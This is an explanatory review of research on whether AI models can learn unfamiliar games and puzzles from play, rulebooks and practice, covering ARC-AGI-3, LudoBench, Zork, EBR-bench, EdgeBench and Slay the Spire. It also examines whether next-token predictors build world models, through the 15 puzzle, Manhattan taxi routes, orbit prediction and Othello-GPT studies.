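Other recent models still fail almost completely. The table compares three of them on ARC-AGI-3 and on its predecessor, ARC-AGI-2, in which the player infers a rule from a few examples and doesn't have to explore:

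| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |

These models can often find a rule when they are given the evidence, but apparently not when they have to collect it by acting. But the two tests use different scoring rules, and harness problems may account for part of the gap, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

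The strongest models may have practised on games like these. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper warns that a developer could have a model generate and solve enormous numbers of similar tasks, then train on the solutions. The foundation believes something like this happened with the first two ARC tests, whether intentionally or not. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the tests' number codes for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned them.

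ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to make this harder by making the private games unlike the public ones. They considered two games too similar if a single program that solved both could be half the length of two separate programs. The foundation's account of Astra doesn't address whether OpenAI trained it on lookalikes. If OpenAI did, the result would still be impressive, because a program that copes with 55 varied new games has learned more than a list of moves. But the skill might be specific to small puzzles on coloured grids.

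### What remains of Togelius's argument

The strongest language models no longer face "almost certain failure." Astra completed nearly all of the games in a set designed to be unlike any existing games, without software built for any of them. According to NYU Tandon's summary of the paper, language models lack the mechanisms to accumulate knowledge over a long interaction, and closing the gap would probably require entirely new architectures. Retained reasoning and compaction seem to be such mechanisms, at least for games that take people minutes, and developers can add them to an existing model. The claim of almost certain failure was reasonable when the best official scores were below 1%, and it still describes many smaller models.

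The challenge of the top 100 games differs from ARC-AGI-3, whose games wait for the player, have a handful of controls and always end in a definite win. Popular Science contrasts chess with *Red Dead Redemption*, a western in which a player can complete missions but the larger aim is much less clear. Other popular games require fast reactions or tens of hours of play, during which the player has to improve with practice. Success at short puzzles is little evidence that a system can do this. The nearest counterexample is a demonstration, cited by OpenAI, in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. This was a single success, and the model could have read about the original game.

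ARC Prize draws a similar limit. It calls Astra meaningful progress but declines to call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), although OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It withholds the label because the games have fixed, predictable rules and closed goals, unlike much of the real world.

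## Can AI systems learn an unfamiliar game from its rulebook and from practice?

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, and people can work them out in minutes. Board games usually come with a rulebook and can take many evenings to learn well. A new player has to apply the written rules to the pieces on the table, and should then improve with each game.

### Questions about a game in progress

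In *LLMs as Rules Oracles*, Peper, Gandra and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models apply a rulebook. They wrote LudoBench, a set of 638 questions about pictures of five board games in progress. The rulebooks range from four pages for Kingdomino to 44 for Pax Renaissance.

In Kingdomino, players build a kingdom from tiles that show different kinds of land, some of them with crowns. Each group of connected squares of one kind scores its number of squares times its number of crowns. The easiest questions only require reading the picture, for example to count the crowns. Others also require the rules, for example to work out the kingdom's score. The hardest are puzzles with several steps, such as finding the two placements that would score the most. One kingdom had five connected grassland squares with three crowns and a swamp square with two, so its score was

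5 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 17

One model answered 11 because it counted only three of the grassland squares.

The nine models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2024 or 2025. The best scores were about 76% on reading the picture and under 13% on the puzzles. These are the averages, next to the scores of three students who played such games as a hobby:

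| Type of question | Nine models | Hobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the picture | 63% | 96.7% |
| Applying the rules | 36% | 89.1% |
| Puzzles with several steps | 8% | 82.2% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because the students could always consult the rulebook, while the models' averages include a condition in which they had no rulebook. But adding the text of the rulebook raised a model's overall score by less than 7 points, so the missing rulebook can't explain a gap of more than 70 points on the puzzles.

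Trouble with the pictures could explain much more of it. Suppose a puzzle depends on eight details, and a model reads each of them correctly 76% of the time, with independent errors. It would read all eight correctly in only

0.76⁸ ≈ 11%

of cases, even if it understood the rules perfectly. LudoBench is therefore good evidence that these models couldn't act as referees at a real table, but weaker evidence that they couldn't learn rules.

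GPT-4o seems to have had trouble both finding the relevant rules and applying them. Peper and colleagues asked it 30 questions about Pax Renaissance and checked whether it found the relevant rule and whether it answered correctly. With the text of the rulebook, it found the rule in 22 cases and answered 14 of those correctly. With pictures of the pages, which include diagrams and examples, it found the rule in 27 cases but answered only 15 correctly. In many of the failures, it identified the rule but misread the board. It also sometimes copied the pattern of a rulebook example that didn't fit the question.

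### Zork and its manual

Zork is a text-only game from 1977, so there are no pictures to misread. The player reads descriptions of places, types commands such as "go north", and earns up to 350 points for exploring and collecting treasure. *Playing With AI* (Gerrits, 2026) tested versions of ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 on the game. Opus scored highest, with only about 75 points, and the average was below 35.

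Half of the runs began with a short prompt and half with detailed guidance from the game's manual. Neither the guidance nor extended reasoning made a visible difference, but each model played only five times with each prompt, so a modest improvement could easily have gone unnoticed.

The models also repeated their mistakes. ChatGPT went back several times to a mailbox it had already emptied. Claude dropped an item in a maze to mark the way, but it made the mistake of choosing its lantern and then reached a dark area without a light. Gerrits doubts that a person would mark a maze like this, but dropping items is a standard way to map a maze in which every room has the same description.

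Gerrits concludes that the models failed to learn from earlier runs, although they could access their previous chats. This is a weak test of learning from practice, because nothing required the models to look at those chats. He also didn't test people for comparison, and Zork is hard for beginners. The game isn't unfamiliar either, since solutions have been in print and online for decades. During one run, Claude said that the maze "has a specific solution", but didn't produce it.

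### A board game that few people know

Epoch AI built EBR-bench as a better test of whether models improve with practice. It uses the board game Earthborne Rangers, in which a player explores a wilderness, overcomes obstacles and pursues objectives. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) explains the choice. The game is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised how to play it well. It consists almost entirely of cards, so poor vision matters little. It also rewards both long-term planning and careful play from turn to turn.

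The models play only the first five days of the story, which take an experienced person two to four hours. They can achieve up to 21 objectives, but have to discover what these are. They have the rulebook, a map and a way to look up cards, and they play the same five days repeatedly. Only the last playthroughs count, so the models can experiment in the earlier ones.

A model remembers earlier games through the summaries from compaction, which happens several times in a single playthrough, and through notes it can write in files and read later. If it discovers in its third game that a certain card is useless, it may well choose the card again in its eighth unless it has recorded this somewhere.

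Epoch first compared the models with one experienced player, who achieved 20 of the 21 objectives. In July and August 2026, it recruited 15 more people with varying experience and paid them to play under conditions close to the models'. Two dropped out early, and the best of the others achieved all 21 objectives.

### No improvement in 30 playthroughs

In July 2026, Epoch reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 playthroughs. Their scores stayed far below an experienced player's. Newer models did somewhat better than older ones, but only because they started with higher scores.

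Much of the difference came from "fatigue", the game's version of damage. Each point of fatigue removes a card from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. A player who takes less fatigue therefore has more turns in which to achieve something. Epoch's figures fit a simple formula for a 24-card deck that also loses one card per round in normal play:

rounds per day ≈ 24 / (1 + fatigue per round)

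| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

The two models rushed towards objectives without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles that caused fatigue. Any playthrough could have revealed this mistake, but they were still making it at the end.

The models also experimented very little. Before each playthrough the player builds a deck, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. The main choices give 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 types of deck. Trying many of these types is an obvious use of practice games, but some models used the same type in every practice game. Older models explored more. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8.

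Poor notes were only part of the problem. When Epoch gave the models advice from an experienced player, they achieved just 2 to 3.5 more objectives, though a later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more. The models of July 2026 were therefore bad at drawing lessons from their games and only moderately good at applying someone else's.

Epoch had only one to three runs per model when it published these results, so it could have missed a small improvement. Generality Labs, which Epoch hired to audit the test, also argued that the set-up held the models back. It found that the models left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes, and it suggested forcing the models to reorganise them regularly. Epoch declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure. That choice is reasonable, but it means the test measures what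 models do with simple software rather than the most they could learn.

### One overpowered card

In September, GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page that lists reports by one of the benchmark's researchers. Epoch banned the card on 22 September and published an account of this in October.

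The card let a player bypass much of the game, including managing fatigue and travel. Using it was legal, and Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* notes that the best human player relied on it too. Earlier models had also played the card, but none had worked out how powerful it could be.

Finding such a card is surely part of learning a game. Competitive card players spend a lot of time looking for them, and nobody would say that the best human player had failed to learn Earthborne Rangers. But finding the card and getting a perfect score don't show that Astra learned from practice. It might have spotted the card's potential while reading the card list before its first game, which would be impressive analysis but not improvement through experience.

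That result also doesn't show that Astra could play the rest of the game well. Removing the card is a small rule change of the kind used throughout this field, and a player who understood fatigue and travel should still do well without it. Epoch found that banning the card had no significant effect on the scores of several other leading models, as expected, because they had never exploited it.

Epoch's published score for Astra now comes from games without the card. Epoch also writes that, since Astra's release, leading models have performed above the median person on average and have occasionally matched the best people. This is a large change from July, but in that statement Epoch doesn't separate games with the card from games without it, so it is unclear how much of Astra's advantage remained after the ban.

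The better evidence of learning is a comparison that Epoch introduced in late July. It gives a model either eight practice games or none, then takes the better of two scored games:

learning score = result with practice − result without practice

Each result is the better of two games, so neither benefits from extra attempts. At the time of the audit, the models' learning scores were either negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives in one version of the experiment, and other leading models had gained 2 or 3. The figure of 5 may slightly overstate Opus's gain, because it is the highest of several results. Still, the claim in the title of Epoch's July report no longer holds for the newest models.

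### Twelve hours of work

In the same month as Epoch's first report, researchers at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, published much more optimistic results. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) describes 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, mathematics and games. An agent works on each task for at least 12 hours. It can run its own tests without limit, and it can submit its work to a hidden judge, which returns a score or other feedback.

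Averaged over all of the tasks, the best score so far rose smoothly for each of the five models. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 39.0 out of 100 after two hours, 45.7 after four, 48.1 after six and 51.3 after twelve. The researchers describe the rise with the formula

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where S_max is the highest score the model seems able to reach, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of that, and β controls how steep the rise is. They derive it from the idea that each success makes related successes easier. If x is the share of the attainable score that the model has reached, then

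dx / d(log t) = β x (1 − x)

Progress is slow at first because there is little to build on (x is small), and it slows again near the end because little is left to gain (1 − x is small).

The formula fits almost perfectly, but this is weaker evidence for the theory than it might seem, because three other S-shaped curves fit nearly as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points instead of 0.39. Progress also looks smooth only when scores are averaged. On single tasks, scores often stayed flat for hours and then jumped.

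A best-so-far score can also rise without any learning. If a player's results were equally likely to be 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8, one game would average 6, but the best of ten would average almost 7.9. The ByteDance researchers therefore compared two ways for Opus 4.8 to spend 12 hours on 17 of the tasks. One continuous run reached 43.0, while the best of six separate two-hour runs reached 36.1. The 6.9-point difference can't come from extra attempts alone. Some of it may come from work that takes longer than two hours, which isn't quite the same as learning.

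The main claim is that learning speed doubles about every three months. The researchers chose 18 tasks on which all the models began with similarly low scores, and measured how much each model's score rose in two hours. The gain grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. But that is only three doublings on a small set of tasks, and scores are capped at 100. A newer model may also gain more because it is better at the work, rather than because it learns more from each piece of feedback.

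### Why the two tests disagree

Both tests included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the choice of models can't explain why the results disagree. They probably disagree because the tests involve different tasks.

One difference between *EdgeBench* and Earthborne Rangers is the feedback they give. In one *EdgeBench* task, reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal, a GPT-5.5 agent submitted its work 224 times. Only 27 submissions improved its best score by at least 0.1 points, but those improvements and the scores for separate parts of the task were enough to show the agent what to fix next. In Earthborne Rangers, a player makes hundreds of decisions before the result is clear, then has to work out which of them mattered.

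What carries over from one attempt to the next may matter even more. An agent improving a program keeps the program between attempts and can restore the old version if a change makes it worse. In Earthborne Rangers, every playthrough starts from the beginning with only the notes and summaries from earlier ones, so the agent has to play better to make progress.

The effect of more memory also differed between the two tests. In EdgeBench, Opus 4.8 scored 4 to 6 points higher when it could keep 1 million tokens in context instead of 200,000. In Earthborne Rangers, it did slightly better when the software summarised the conversation earlier, and GPT-5.5 improved by a wider margin.

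Finally, EdgeBench averages over 134 tasks, while Earthborne Rangers is a single game. A model that improved on most tasks but not on others would still produce a smooth upward curve, and Earthborne Rangers could be a task on which it doesn't improve. The two results are compatible, but an average can't show whether a model will improve at one particular job.

### Slay the Spire

Slay the Spire is a video game that similarly mixes deck-building and tactics. The player fights a series of enemies with cards, adds new cards along the way and starts over after dying. Unlike Earthborne Rangers, it is very popular, so models' training data probably includes a lot about it.

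Epoch's SpireClimb benchmark tests AI systems on Slay the Spire and its sequel. Chen (2026), in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel*, reports that the leading models win over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Six months earlier, the best models struggled to win at all (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). This is rapid progress from one model to the next, but it isn't evidence that any single model improves with practice.

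*Slay the Spire 2* came out in March 2026. As the blog post *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* explains, the game keeps the basic structure of the original, so even a model whose training data ended before its release could apply general advice about the first game to the new cards and enemies.

The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* describes an experiment on the sequel by researchers at Alaya Lab, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other institutions. Before each decision, their system, AgenticSTS, writes a new prompt from the current state, the relevant rules, summaries of earlier games and a library of tactical advice, instead of showing the model a growing record of the game. At the lowest difficulty, the agent won 3 of 10 games without the stored rules, summaries and advice, and 6 of 10 with the library. The game's developers say people win 16% of games at this level.

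Ten games are too few to establish that the library helped. Even if the library made no difference, a gap of three wins or more would appear about a quarter of the time. The researchers also wrote some of the advice themselves, so the agent didn't learn that part from practice. A more relevant result is that the agent reached difficulty levels 6 to 8 when it kept learning between games, compared with 2 to 4 when it didn't.

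### Reviewing each game

Rada and Lisý, who tested models on disguised tic-tac-toe, also gave a model a memory of its past games. Their method, REAPER, tries to solve a basic problem of learning from games. A player learns the result only at the end, so a simple memory would label every move in a lost game as bad, even if the player made three good moves and one blunder.

After each game, REAPER has the model review each of its moves, judging whether the move was sound when played and whether it helped or hurt the final result. The software stores these reviews and adds them to the prompt when a similar position comes up. After every 20 practice games, the model condenses its recent reviews and existing rules into a new short list of general rules. The new list gives the model advice for positions it hasn't met, and rewriting it lets the model drop rules that later games contradicted. Generality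 Labs had found that the models playing Earthborne Rangers failed to do this with their notes.

Rada and Lisý tested the method with GPT-5 nano, a small model, on ordinary tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, where a draw is the best possible result. After 100 practice games, the model drew 86.8% of the time. It drew 81.8% with a simpler memory that recorded only moves and results, and 82.6% with the reviews but no general rules. The model also generated fewer tokens per move as it practised, so the improvement didn't come from longer reasoning.

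The 5-point gain is statistically significant, but not by a wide margin (p = 0.018 in Rada and Lisý's one-sided test over ten runs per method). Its scope is also very narrow, because GPT-5 nano already knew tic-tac-toe and the game is so small that many positions from practice come up again in the test. In a game like Earthborne Rangers, the same position might never recur, so the model would have to rely mostly on the general rules. It would also have to judge its own moves in a game it didn't yet play well.

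## Do models that predict correctly have a model of the world?

The tests so far evaluated AI systems by their moves, answers and scores, but not by how the systems produced them. A system with a correct internal model of a situation, called a world model, could work out what to do in cases it had never seen. But it isn't obvious that learning to predict the next token would produce such a model.

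### Failing a puzzle that is already solved

In the 15 puzzle, the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until the numbers are in order. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model only on solutions to this puzzle. A separate program, the teacher, produced a million solutions. Each began with the 16 squares of a scrambled board, then listed the tiles to slide, and ended with a full stop.

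The model then solved 99.9% of 3,000 new random boards, nearly always with the same moves the teacher would have made. It can't have memorised the boards, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements and the model had trained on about one in ten million of them.

Next, Bhatia gave the model a board that was one move from the solution. The model made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved, where it only had to produce the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

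Bhatia's explanation is that such models imitate their training data, and randomly scrambled boards are almost never easy. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training boards probably included none.

Yet the solved board had come up a million times in training, at the end of every solution. Each time it followed a long list of moves, and the model would have had to work out the position from them. It may instead have learned to recognise the teacher's typical last moves. A player who kept track of the tiles would treat a solved board as solved, however it was reached.

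### How a wrong picture gives right answers

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses an invented game to show that a program can score highly on single steps without a model of the game. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. It can choose an illegal move only near the end, when some columns are full.

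A model can therefore keep a wrong picture of a situation as long as that picture usually leads to the same next step as the right one. Changing the conditions can produce cases where the two pictures lead to different steps, as freezing the opponent's paddle did in Pong.

### Two tests on four junctions

To catch such errors, Vafa and colleagues borrowed an idea from the theory of automata. A finite automaton is a list of states, with rules for which steps are possible in each state and where they lead. A street map works this way if the junctions are the states and the turns are the steps. Take four junctions in a square, with two-way streets along all four sides:

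| | |
|---|---|
| A | B |
| C | D |

A taxi that starts at A can reach D by going east and then south, or south and then east. From D it can go north or west, whichever route it took. Sequences of moves that lead to the same state must therefore allow the same continuations. A model that allows "north" after one route to D but not the other is treating D as two different junctions.

Now suppose roadworks close the street between A and B. A taxi can then only go south from either junction, so a model that confused the two would still get the next turn right. It could get the following turn wrong, because going south from A leads to C, where the taxi can turn east, and going south from B leads to D, where it can't. The model has to tell apart histories that lead to different states, and a tester may have to look several steps ahead to check that it does.

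The researchers score the comparison of different states with two ratios:

recall = real differences the model makes ÷ all real differences

precision = real differences the model makes ÷ all differences the model makes

A model that allows "south, east" from both A and B misses a real distinction, which lowers its recall. A model that allows "south, north" from only one of them draws a false distinction, which lowers its precision. When two histories lead to the same state, there are no real distinctions, so the score is the share of cases in which the model draws none. Bhatia's model drew a false distinction when it ended its long solutions correctly but kept moving on a board that started out solved.

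### The impossible map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to models trained on directions through Manhattan, which has 4,580 junctions on their map. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated turn-by-turn directions between them. They trained one model on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after small random changes to the distances, and a third on random wanderings. The model trained on the shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

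| Training routes | Legal next turns | Same place, same continuations | Different places, precision | Different places, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest with altered distances | 100% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random | 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The low recall in the first two rows may somewhat understate what those models had learned. A model counted as allowing a turn only if it gave that turn a probability above 1%. The training routes for these models included no legal turns in the wrong direction, so the models may have given such turns almost no probability even if they had learned the streets correctly. This objection doesn't apply to the model trained on random routes, which included all sorts of turns. That model told different places apart almost perfectly, but in half of the cases it treated the same place differently depending on how the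 taxi had got there.

The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each model's directions. Their software used real streets where possible and added a new one only when a route made no sense otherwise. The map for the random-route model still contained streets that ran east although the model labeled them northwest, and others that could exist only as flyovers. To check whether a few wrong turns could explain these streets, the researchers added errors at the same rate to routes from the real map. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to Manhattan.

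Then they introduced detours. At each turn, there was some chance that a random legal turn would replace the one the model had chosen. These are the shares of trips that still reached their destination by legal turns:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random routes | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

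The shortest routes in the training data had about 38 turns on average. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of such trips without any detour is

0.99³⁸ ≈ 68%

which is almost exactly the share that the shortest-route model completed. A single detour therefore seems to have been enough to ruin most trips. A driver with a correct map would simply have planned a new route.

The random-route model coped well with detours even though its map was also impossible. A system with an incoherent map can evidently still be robust if its training has covered the situations that come up. The variety of its training routes may not be the only reason the model did well, since it trained on 91 million routes and the shortest-route model trained on 2.9 million.

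### Kepler or Newton?

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later derived these ellipses from a law of gravity that also applies to other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

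They trained a model on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions in new ones almost perfectly. Next they trained it a little further to give the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, which is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the model's predictions already depended on masses and distances, it should have needed only a few examples to learn how to combine them. The researchers gave it the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and its answers for the rest were poor.

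The researchers also trained the model on forces from thousands of other systems, then had software search for a formula that matched its answers. The software found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), so it didn't depend on distance. The formulas themselves don't reveal much, because this kind of search returns something even when the answers follow no simple law. But when the researchers gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law from its answers all five times, so the task was possible for a system that had the right quantities.

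A model without Newton's law could still have some other world model. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame part of the orbit model's failure on how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. At the start of training, the model's representations of neighbouring positions were no more alike than those of distant ones, and even after training it represented space only roughly. It could hardly use such a representation to calculate a force that depends on distance.

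Liu and colleagues trained similar networks on the coordinates themselves, adding random noise so that the networks learned to correct small errors. They then varied how many past positions a network could use and checked how well its internal activity matched two sets of quantities. A value of 1 in the table is a perfect match.

| Past positions available | Shape of the ellipse | Gravitational force |
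|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

Two recent positions are enough to estimate where a planet is and how fast it is moving, and predicting its path with Newton's laws requires nothing else from its past. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. Over long stretches, these Keplerian networks predicted more accurately than networks that used Newton's deeper law, because noise in any single position affected them less.

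This is good evidence that the original failure came partly from the set-up, not from a general inability of such networks. However, Liu and colleagues already knew the form of Newton's equations, which is why they limited the networks to two positions. The planets also all orbited the same sun, so the networks never had to learn how the sun's mass affects the force. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

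### A board inside the network

The best evidence that predicting sequences can produce a world model comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can therefore change many squares, but the list of moves records only where each new disc was placed.

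*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a model called Othello-GPT, trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the names of the squares, such as C5, and never the rules or a picture of the board. In new games, 0.01% of the moves it rated most likely were illegal. The researchers also trained a version without games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That version's error rate was only 0.02%, so memory of whole games can't explain the result.

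To look for a board inside the model, the researchers used a probe, a small separate network that takes the model's internal activity and predicts whether each square is empty, black or white. Its error rate was as low as 1.7% per square, compared with about 26% when they probed an untrained model. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to hearing a creature call out legal moves, then finding seeds beside it laid out in a grid that matches the current position.

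A probe shows that the information is there but not that the model uses it. Probes could also read a taxi's location from Vafa and colleagues' models more than 90% of the time, and those models still failed the tests above. Li and colleagues therefore altered Othello-GPT's internal activity until the probe's reading of one square changed, for example from white to black. They then compared the moves the model predicted with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it left out:

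| Type of board | Errors before the alteration | Errors after the alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Possible in a legal game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Impossible in a legal game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The model's moves followed the altered board almost perfectly, even on boards that could never have come up in training. This is hard to explain unless the internal board helps determine the moves.

Li and colleagues' simplest probes, which could only add up weighted signals, got at least 20% of the squares wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that simple probes work well if they classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of by black and white. The model predicts moves for both players in turn, so it makes sense that it would record the board from the point of view of whoever moves next. Researchers can easily miss a representation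 if they look for it in the wrong terms, and this may also be true when they search for Newton's forces in a model that has learned Kepler's ellipses.

Other networks have produced the same result. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

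### One rule or many?

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which Othello-GPT first updates its internal board and then uses it to find the legal moves. Researchers disagree about how it updates the board. It might use a general procedure, like a person who knows one rule for trapping discs and applies it everywhere, or it might use a large collection of narrow rules that together give the right board nearly every time.

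Researchers who examined the network's individual units found many narrow rules. When somebody has just played A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule shifts the model's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards the same player. This rule is sometimes wrong, but other rules usually correct it later in the calculation. It doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

The network's design may make it hard to apply a single rule for trapping discs. Such a rule needs the finished board from the previous move. But the network processes every move through a fixed series of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers worked out about previous moves. By the time the previous board is finished, too few layers remain to use it for the current one.

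Narrow rules don't contradict Li and colleagues' finding, because a model can use an internal board whether it produces that board with narrow rules or a general one. The two should give different results only when a pattern is new. Removing all the games that open with C5 doesn't test this, since the same local patterns come up after other openings. A better test would remove every game in which a player traps discs along one particular edge, then check whether the model can do it there. It would succeed only if it had learned a general rule rather than a collection of local ones.

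There is also some doubt about how much of the board such models represent. In their orbit paper, Vafa and colleagues trained a network of a different type, called Mamba, to reconstruct the whole board after it had learned to predict moves. It often got some squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The training had rewarded only the prediction of moves, so the network had little reason to get the other squares right. This is compatible with the good results from probes. If a probe is right about each square 98.3% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 squares right on only

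0.983⁶⁴ ≈ 33%

of boards.

Vafa and colleagues conclude from several such tests that Othello models don't rely on the board when they learn something new. But some of their own results are evidence against this. A model that had already learned to predict moves was 95.6% accurate when trained to judge which colour had more discs, a question unrelated to legal moves. A model trained from scratch was 75.4% accurate. The first model must have carried over something useful about the board.

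Training data matters for Othello models, as it did in Manhattan. The taxi study applied its two tests to both of Li and colleagues' Othello models. The model trained on random games did well and played almost perfectly even when the researchers replaced some of its moves. The model trained on championship games did badly and failed as soon as they replaced moves. Good players avoid most of the legal moves, so their games contain fewer kinds of position, which may explain the gap. But the championship model also trained on far fewer games, about 112,000 compared with 20 million, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

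### From small models to large ones

Most of these models learned one task from one kind of data, and they had to choose each step without writing anything down. A large language model has read many different descriptions of chess, gravity and Manhattan. If it reasons before answering, it can also write out the position after every move, so it doesn't have to keep track of everything internally. The small experiments therefore can't show how good the world models of large systems are, but they do establish that correct next steps are weak evidence of a correct world model in a system of any size.

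Direct evidence on that question is limited because outsiders can't probe the internal activity of the leading commercial models and have to infer what is inside from the answers. Vafa and colleagues adapted their tests to puzzles in which clues say where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated them consistently in only 21% of cases. The best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 110B, scored 53%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model.

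The orbit paper includes a small test of three reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions and the force at ten points, and had to fill in the remaining forces. Most of the results were poor, but the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data, so they may have failed because they didn't recognize that it was relevant, rather than because they hadn't learned it.

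*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.1 8B on the 8-puzzle, a three-by-three version of Bhatia's puzzle, without letting them run code. The models often lost track of the tiles and made invalid moves, as language models also did on unfamiliar chessboards. But none of them solved a puzzle even when software supplied only the valid moves, so poor planning must have contributed too. Bhatia's far smaller model solved a larger puzzle almost every time because it was trained on a million examples, so success or failure at such a puzzle is weak evidence of general ability.

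Training can also improve a large model's knowledge of how a situation changes. *From Word to World* (2025) trained language models to predict the result of each action in text-based environments. With enough varied training data, the models kept a consistent account of the situation over long interactions, and agents that used their predictions made safer decisions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) reports that ordinary text may give language models some of this knowledge, but that training on records of actions and their results makes them better at predicting consequences. These findings are encouraging, but they concern models trained specifically to make such predictions.

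A language model can also write down its world model, as GPT-6 Astra did when it noted the rules of unknown games. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, had five language models turn descriptions of situations into formal games that planning software could use. Where the test had reference answers, 134 of the 135 results passed a strict check for mechanical errors, but only 28 of those 134 exactly matched the reference in structure. Some of the others may be reasonable alternatives, because a description can often be formalised in several ways, but a planner would also accept any that described the wrong game.

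## Do the failures reach everyday questions, medicine and robots?

Games and puzzles suit this research because an experimenter can change one rule and still know the right answer, and a wrong move does no harm. The same failures would matter much more when someone asks a language model for practical advice, relies on it for a diagnosis or lets a robot work in their kitchen. Researchers have found similar failures when testing all three uses, but they have much less evidence about how often these happen in ordinary use.

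### Walk or drive to the car wash?

Suppose somebody wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks a language model whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there to be washed. The question doesn't state this, but it does mention a short distance, which would be a good reason to walk for almost any other errand. A model that uses only the facts in the question will therefore get it wrong. Altered riddles and word problems, by contrast, usually contain everything the solver needs.

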